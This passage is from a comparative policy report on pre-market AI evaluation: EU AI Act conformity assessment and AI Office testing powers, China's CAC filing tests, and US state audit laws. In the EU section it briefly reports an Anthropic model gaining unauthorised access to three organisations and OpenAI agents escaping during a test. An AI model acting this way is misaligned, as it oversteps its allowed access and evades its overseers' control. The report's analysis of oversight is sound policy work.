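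An experiment in the same paper illustrates how much those choices can hide. Yorke used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the prompt. All eight were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, so they would all have met a pass mark of 68%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. If a recruitment tool behaved like this, an applicant's place on the shortlist could depend on a technical choice that barely changed the tool's overall score. Yorke also raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, by counting only the questions on which all eight agreed.

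The provider records all this in a technical file, which covers the system's design, data, test results, human oversight and plans for monitoring after sale. Punzi and colleagues found that the file may be hardest to complete where it matters most, when the tool is built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider is then legally responsible for the result but may not be able to find out how that model was trained or tested. The omnibus partly addresses this by exposing companies to fines if they break the Act's rule that model suppliers and providers must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give.

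The last step before the paperwork is what the Act calls internal control. The Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* page reproduces the legal text, under which the provider itself does three things:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the tool complies.
3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and plans to monitor it, matches the file.

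The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. The public will be able to look up the tool's purpose and read its instructions, which must state its accuracy, but will not be able to see the technical file. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can demand the file later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the tool is sold.

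### When an outsider has to check

Article 43 sets the rules on who assesses what, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the text as it stood before the omnibus. The outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has examined and approved for the job. Most notified bodies are private, and the provider chooses and pays one, so they belong with the licensed private evaluators described at the start of this report.

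| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in products under listed EU safety laws | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

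When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the intended users of a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. For the seven areas in the third row, which include hiring, exams, credit, welfare and policing, the standard procedure is for providers to assess their own systems, including when the stakes are high.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces this design to older EU product law, which relies on standards and declarations instead of approval by a public authority. That approach suits products whose dangers engineers know how to measure. It is less convincing for a hiring tool, where the main danger is unfair treatment and experts disagree about how to measure fairness. The Commission may later require notified bodies in the other seven areas without going back to the legislature. It must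 first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

One example of the stricter route is software that detects a collapsed lung on an X-ray, like the American devices that were less accurate at a second hospital. European medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software, and that requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, the same notified body will check the AI Act's requirements along with the medical ones, so the manufacturer will not need a separate assessment.

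The notified body reads the technical file and can get access to the training and test data. If the manufacturer tested the software at only one hospital, the notified body can ask for results from another, and it must run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only if other methods have failed to establish whether the software meets the requirements. If the training data are unsuitable, the manufacturer must retrain the model before applying again. No outside body has comparable powers over a recruitment tool before it is sold.

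Either product needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment. This is a sensible way to handle AI products that change after approval, though it depends on the provider being able to predict those changes.

### Which general-purpose models face the strictest rules

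The second track applies to models that can do many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The testing duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's American bill.

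Developers can estimate the figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values set by training) and the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it, so the rules can cover capable models trained with less computation.

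Developers of these models must tell the Commission when they know they are building one. They must also evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American executive order is much narrower and covers only cyber abilities.

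### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The requirement that the evaluator be independent of the developer comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they are meeting their legal duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

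Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, maintain good security and protect confidential information. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. AISI has to ask for this guarantee.

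One of two exceptions lets a company skip outside testing for a given risk if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating weeks of work for a minor update, but the company makes the comparison itself, and AISI's results show how much a seemingly small change can matter.

The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and cannot appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some such exception is hard to avoid while good evaluators are scarce. But a company could advertise terms that the best evaluators would refuse, such as a few days of limited access, and then report that it had found nobody suitable. The AI Office should therefore check the terms offered as well as whether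 the company advertised.

Signatories include the results in a report to the AI Office, normally submitted by the day of launch. The Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, and the Code sets no waiting period for the Office to study the findings.

### The AI Office's power to run its own tests

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It may then evaluate a model if the company's answers to its questions are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Launching a model is not itself grounds for an evaluation.

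The Office can carry out the evaluation with its own staff or appoint outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to the model through an API, and to its source code, its weights and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed for the connection, and can make the company turn off logging so that it can't see the tests.

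On paper, this is much of what independent evaluators have been requesting for years. AISI cannot insist on any of it, but a developer that refuses the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The same rules may make it difficult to find experts. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources when judging a candidate's independence, as well as any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but many people with recent experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the companies. The Commission can still appoint them, because previous contracts do not automatically disqualify a candidate. It can choose experts from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel, and the developer may object with reasons.

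The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous test result alone would not necessarily be enough, but the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that such a result will often coincide with a breach. The British committee wants this power to block models, which the Australian plan lacks. Developers also get protections that the American export controls did not clearly provide, such as at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

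### What the Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after a year of technical discussions with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, such discussions remain the first choice, with formal powers held in reserve. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

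The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right for the first letters, as he is a lawyer writing about how companies handled them. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which in EU enforcement usually means that a company may decline to answer but can be fined for a misleading answer.

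On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, including the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

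Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The original Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents escaped during a test. However, developers have to notify the Commission while they are still building a powerful model, and a duty to assess and reduce its risks would mean little if it began only at release. The Commission's case will be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the incident happened. If it loses the argument, the EU, like the other countries in this report, will have strong powers over released models but weak powers over unreleased ones.

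None of these accounts mentions a fine, a recall or an evaluation under Article 92. The Office has asked questions, but it is too early to tell whether it can run a difficult test well. It may have plenty of time to pursue an infringement. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. That may deter companies from stalling, but it would do little to stop a dangerous model in the week before launch. The omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office but no figure.

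The omnibus also makes the Office responsible for outside assessment before sale when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission will delegate the tests to notified bodies, and the provider will pay them. Since biometrics is the only area in Annex III that can require a notified body, the change will probably affect few products.

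### Sandboxes and trials in real conditions

Companies that want a regulator's advice before committing to an assessment can use a regulatory sandbox, where they develop and test AI systems under supervision for a limited time. Article 57 requires every member state to provide at least one, alone or jointly with others. The omnibus lets the AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises.

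Britain's financial regulator ran the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and in 2024 Ahern counted 19 EU countries with sandboxes for financial technology, including Estonia. Those schemes helped firms whose products did not fit the existing rules. By contrast, the AI Act introduced sandboxes together with new rules for AI, so their main purpose is to help companies understand and meet those rules.

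Entry to a sandbox is voluntary, and small companies and start-ups have priority. Suppose the maker of the recruitment tool applies and agrees a plan with the national authority, setting out what it will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The data protection authority also takes part because CVs contain personal data. The company might try out its measures of fairness, find that the tool scores older applicants too low, and correct it under the national authority's supervision. The national authority cannot waive the Act's requirements, but it will not fine a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The company is still liable for any harm it causes.

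When a company leaves the sandbox, it receives written proof of what it did there and a report on the results. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take both documents into account, which may speed up an assessment. But, as Ahern stresses, neither document creates a legal presumption that the system complies, whereas following a harmonised standard does. A company may therefore prefer to wait for the standards, especially if it is nervous about showing unfinished technology to the authority that will later police it.

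Ahern also worries that national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently and that companies will choose the most lenient one. To address this, the omnibus requires common rules on how authorities run and supervise sandboxes. Ahern is also concerned that sandboxes take up a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies that get in, a problem that is harder to fix. Studies have linked financial sandboxes to more venture investment, but the evidence on whether they increased competition is mixed.

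Article 60 also allows providers to test systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must usually give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An employer could therefore have the recruitment tool rank consenting applicants and compare the results with a shortlist made separately by its staff, but it could not secretly reject people on the tool's advice as an experiment.

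Such a trial could expose problems like those of the collapsed-lung devices before a product goes on sale. The omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and allowed member states to set up similar trials for products under separate laws, such as cars and aircraft. But the provider runs the trial, so the evidence is independent only if someone else checks the results.

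Companies that need equipment more than legal advice can use the EU's testing and experimentation facilities, four networks of sites that opened in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million. The networks cover manufacturing, healthcare, farming and smart cities. For instance, a firm can try a nearly finished farm robot in a real field. The firm can use the results in its technical file, but the facility does not certify the product.

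### Standards, assessors and cost

The lack of harmonised standards is the most serious practical problem with product certification. Without standards, requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy are hard to apply, and companies and regulators will interpret them differently. In biometrics, Article 43 also requires providers to use a notified body whenever no standard or substitute specification exists, so late standards increase the demand for assessors while few have been approved.

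The EU has responded mainly by postponing the rules. This gives the standards bodies another 16 months for the uses in Annex III and another year for regulated products. It also means that people will apply for jobs and loans through unassessed systems for longer, and some of those systems will remain exempt after the rules begin. The new timetable does not depend on the standards being ready, so companies could face the same difficulty in December 2027.

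The omnibus aims to relieve the shortage of assessors by letting notified bodies that already work under other product laws check AI requirements too, provided that authorities have examined their independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act, through a single application if their product law allows one. This will help most with medical devices, where experienced bodies already exist, though a body used to assessing scanners and implants may not be able to find a subtle fault in a neural network.

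Industry complains most often about cost, and legislators conceded in the omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected". When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the price. The final law differs from the proposal, and the average does not show the expense of a company's first quality management system, which burdens small firms most.

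Small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a shorter form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. Those with no partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. These concessions reduce paperwork, but companies must still test their systems. Allowing self-assessment in seven of the eight areas saves companies far more, but it also means that an employer buying a recruitment tool will usually have to rely on the seller's own statement that it passed.

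## China: testing and registration before a public launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let officials try it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reviews each service together with its provincial offices, and the company may not launch without a filing number. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe this as pre-market approval, although its Chinese name, *beian*, means putting something on record. In the European Union, by contrast, a company that makes a recruitment tool will usually be able to assess it without showing it to anyone.

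### From self-assessment to filing number

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, but according to Pi and colleagues, in practice it covers every AI service open to the public, including those developed abroad.

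Article 17 does not mention tests by officials. Its filing requirement refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Officials began testing generative AI before launch anyway, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. One lawyer said that the practice had come first and lawmaking might follow. Companies typically complete two filings, an easy one for the algorithm and a much harder one for the large model.

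A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for the harder filing:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and gathers documents on the model, its training data and its content moderation.
2. It tests the service and writes a safety assessment report.
3. It sends the provincial office the report, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and accounts for trying the service.
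4. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or the model and applies again.
5. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review.
6. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds it to a public list.

A company can hire a firm to do the assessment in step 2, and the national testing standard also serves as a reference for such firms.

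The provincial office gets two test accounts, one with the company's extra moderation and one without. Testers compare the two to see whether the model behaves acceptably by itself or depends on filters. AISI asks developers for something similar, but also for a "helpful-only" version, which the Guangzhou guide does not mention. Chinese officials therefore appear to get a large file of documents but only query access to the model, which makes hidden abilities hard to find.

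Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies only had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argued that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, since it lets officials send a model back for changes. A company can keep adjusting its model and reapplying, so no rejection is final. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot work out how many applicants gave up.

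The public does not see the test results either. Pi and colleagues found that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released basic details, such as a service's name and purpose, in Word files rather than a single searchable database. Access to these details may be improving. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for filing generative AI and other algorithms, where the public should also be able to look up filings, according to its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

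### What the national standard tests

Companies base their assessments on the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document called TC260-003. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues found that it has become the benchmark for approval in practice. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, which gave them a say in the requirements their own services are assessed against. Companies often help write technical standards because they have the expertise.

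The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
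| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Two smaller question banks test when the model refuses to answer. One has questions it should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks. The other has questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

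| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The model may refuse at most 15 questions in a sample of 300 harmless ones.

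The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the standard, but the sizes of the banks and samples, and the two refusal limits, are in an appendix marked "for reference". A company could therefore in principle use another method for the refusal tests, although the provincial office might not accept it.

The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not train on that source. People then check at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for its tests and filters. It updates the list every week and the question banks every month.

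### How much a pass proves

Suppose a model refuses 93% of all the questions it should refuse, below the required 95%. To pass with a sample of 300, it needs at least 285 refusals. It would average 279, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about 4.4, so it would still pass by chance about one time in ten. A model with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail more than four times in ten. To be nearly certain of passing, a company needs a model with a true rate of about 97%.

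Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a company tested the 93% model on three fresh samples, it would have about a 27% chance of passing at least once. The company draws the samples for its own assessment, so it could report only the best result.

A model can also fail completely on one risk and still have a high overall pass rate. Fifty questions make up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model that gave unacceptable answers to all fifty questions about health discrimination, for example, would score about 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk.

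A more basic weakness is that the company writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company trains the model on the questions it later uses for the assessment, the score may be a poor measure of how the model handles new ones. The provincial office's own tests are the main safeguard, as long as it uses questions the company has not seen.

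### Who can avoid the full review

The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore build an assistant for its own staff, and a developer can train and test a powerful model internally, without filing either. The filing rules would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. However, Bit Wise heard that officials interpreted "public" broadly and sometimes included products meant only for businesses.

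A lighter procedure, called registration, applies to products that use an already filed model through an API. The provincial office handles it, and the Guangzhou guide does not require these companies to submit a safety assessment report. This avoids testing the same model hundreds of times, but it may miss problems that come from a product's own instructions and connected tools.

The Measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights. They regulate services, so it is unclear whether a developer that only posts weights online for download has to file. This gap is significant because users abroad could download a model before any official had reviewed it, even if the developer later needed approval to offer it to the Chinese public.

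Foreign companies are not exempt. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for AI services on phones from seven manufacturers, including Apple and Samsung (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*). Apple's filing is evidence against the British argument that a country cannot impose such rules alone, since it shows that a large foreign company will accept approval before launch to serve a market it values. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers. Alibaba said its Qwen model would be part of Apple's service, so Apple did not have to persuade an American developer to submit a model to Chinese officials.

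### How many services have passed, and how long it takes

The number of approved services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) has the latest figures.

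| Date | Services with a full filing | Products with a lighter registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The older register of algorithms is much larger, with 5,822 entries by November 2025, and includes systems that never went through the harder filing.

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the full filing, about 15 a week. The Chinese system has much wider coverage than AISI or CAISI, but at that pace officials are unlikely to spend weeks of specialist work on each service. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed documents they demand.

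Estimates of how long approval takes range from two to six months. The city of Beijing has cut its average to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which relays a press conference there. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a compliance vendor's page, estimates three to six months for a full filing. The vendor may be counting preparation time that the city leaves out, and it also has a reason to make the process sound difficult.

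Local governments want more approvals because they treat a filing as an economic success. Beijing advertises that it has more filed models than any other city, and Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. The provincial offices that run the tests work alongside these governments and may feel pressure to pass local companies.

### What happens after launch

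A company has to display its filing number and the name of the model it uses. It must report changes to its filing within ten working days, and under the standard it should assess the service again after an important update. The company does this second assessment itself, although the new version may behave quite differently from the one officials tried.

Under the Measures, officials can inspect a service, demand explanations of its training data and suspend it if the company refuses to correct a serious problem. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Some app stores now require a registration number before they list an AI app, which gives small developers a practical reason to comply even if inspectors would not notice their products.

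Officials do act after launch. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of services and products on the CAC's two lists in October. The newsletter does not break the figure down, but a number this large suggests that many products reached the public without approval or changed after receiving it.

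### Political control and safety

The same tests serve both political censorship and the protection of users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its introduction to TC260-003 that other countries also recognise risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, but that the rules on answering questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to China's censored internet. In its introduction to a 2024 draft of the current standard, CSET judged that the draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

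The question bank can be mostly non-political. It must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under "socialist core values", which makes 400 of the 2,000 questions, and several of these risks, such as terrorism and pornography, would concern regulators in most countries. The minimum for discrimination is higher, at 450. But a company chooses much of the rest, and the officials' own tests may have a different balance. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the top priority in those tests.

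Politics has a stronger influence on the refusal tests. A company might prefer its chatbot to avoid every question about China's political system, but the limit on refusals means the chatbot has to answer most of these questions, and its answers must pass the content test. The limit also helps people who ask harmless questions about health or discrimination, which an overcautious model would refuse to answer.

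A single pass rate covers both kinds of risk, so when a model scores 92%, its failures could be leaks of personal information or criticism of the government. Anyone using Chinese results to judge a model's safety in another country would need a separate score for each kind of risk.

### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Questions about weapons could come under terrorism or national security, but they test whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not how much it could help an attacker. The standard requires companies to look for backdoors and software flaws, which helps protect the model from attackers but doesn't measure how well the model could carry out an attack.

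The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for cyber and biological risks, and researchers at Fudan University have tested whether models can copy themselves. But neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a company to run such tests before launch or include the results in its filing. A worrying result would therefore not automatically stop a launch, although officials might use their broad security powers to intervene.

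Some Chinese experts want these tests to come before release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a Beijing-based international organisation, calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for developers to set capability limits in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. Contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but the report has no legal force and does not represent their employers' views.

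Rules for agents are further along, though incomplete. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on agent safety, describes a policy from the CAC and two other national bodies that directs regulators in sensitive sectors to decide where agents may operate and to use measures such as testing and product recalls. China's standards body is also preparing a mandatory security standard for agents, which, unlike GB/T 45654-2025, would be binding in its own right. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, the Chinese regime did not yet cover agents at all.

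In July 2026 China's planning agency said it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could give officials' tests the explicit legal basis they now lack and extend them to dangerous capabilities.

### The most developed compulsory regime, or mainly a test of speech

China arguably has the most developed compulsory regime, judged by control over public launches. Officials test services before release and can keep them off the market, whereas Britain and the United States rely on voluntary testing and the EU does not require its AI Office to approve a model before release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules cover AI outputs more completely than any other regime, but it bases that judgement largely on the rules for labelling AI-generated content.

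Critics are also right that China tests mainly speech, because all 31 risks concern the content of training data and answers. A chatbot that was excellent at hacking could pass if it answered the test questions properly. Approval in China is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot does not pose the dangers that most concern AISI and CAISI.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing system of compulsory assessments, monitoring and rapid response could be extended to more severe risks. This would be easier than creating a new regulator, since companies already submit their services and officials can already withhold approval. But testers would need different skills, more time with each model, and versions that haven't been trained to refuse requests. They could not test 15 services a week this way, so the CAC would probably have to reserve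 the deeper tests for the few most capable models. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was already thinking of limiting the thorough review to high-risk models.

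## Private evaluators required by American state law

Illinois will soon require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly safety audit by a private auditor that the developer chooses and pays. Similarly, listed companies must have outside accountants audit their books, and investors rely on those audits. A state that uses private auditors does not need a testbed or a staff of specialists like AISI's, but it does need rules that stop auditors from being lenient with their clients.

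Other states have hesitated to require outside audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, found that state bills are largely alike in requiring developers to publish a plan for managing the worst risks, but differ on whether an outsider must check it. New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the state's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and a Michigan bill that still contains one is not close to passing. Congress could also override state laws on AI development, as a draft federal bill described in Mintz's *AI* (2026) would do for three years.

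### What Illinois, Massachusetts and California require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

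Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

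The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text in May, sets out the detailed rules for auditors. The signed act may differ in places. Under the amendment, the auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

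A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $15 million. The largest developers earn far more than $500 million a year, so they may worry more about the publicity from a bad audit than about the fine.

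The Massachusetts Senate went further on 24 July 2026, when it passed a $575 million economic development bill. Section 164 of the Senate's text, S.3228, would create a frontier AI law. The bill has 365 policy sections, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). In early December it was still in conference, where the House and Senate negotiate a common version.

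The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush, would require each large developer to undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and an independent evaluation of its frontier models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would also review the risk report that the company has to publish every 180 days.

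Anthropic reportedly broke with other technology companies over this proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, does not require an audit or an outside test. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator starting in 2030, but they removed it before the final vote. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it can comply by reporting that none did. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

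| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts S.3228, with the Rush amendment | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | The same | The same |
| Audit of the company | Every year | Every year | None |
| Outside test of the models | None | At least every 120 days | None |
| Who picks the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one |
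| Who pays | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | The developer, if it wants one |
| What the public sees | A redacted audit report | A redacted audit report and the evaluator's own report | The company's summary |
| Earliest start for outside checks | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, as drafted | No requirement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed | In conference | In force |

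None of the three measures requires an outside check before a particular launch. Under the Massachusetts amendment, a developer could release a new model the day after an evaluation and wait up to four months for the next evaluation. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable frontier models, which could include unreleased ones, so they might test some models before launch. But the amendment would not give them or the state any power to stop a release after a bad result.

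### Checking the company's rules and testing its model

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Suppose a developer's framework promises stronger filters for any model that scores above 70% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Its model scores 65%, and the company releases it without the stronger filters. The company would pass the audit because an auditor could confirm that it ran the test and followed its own rule.

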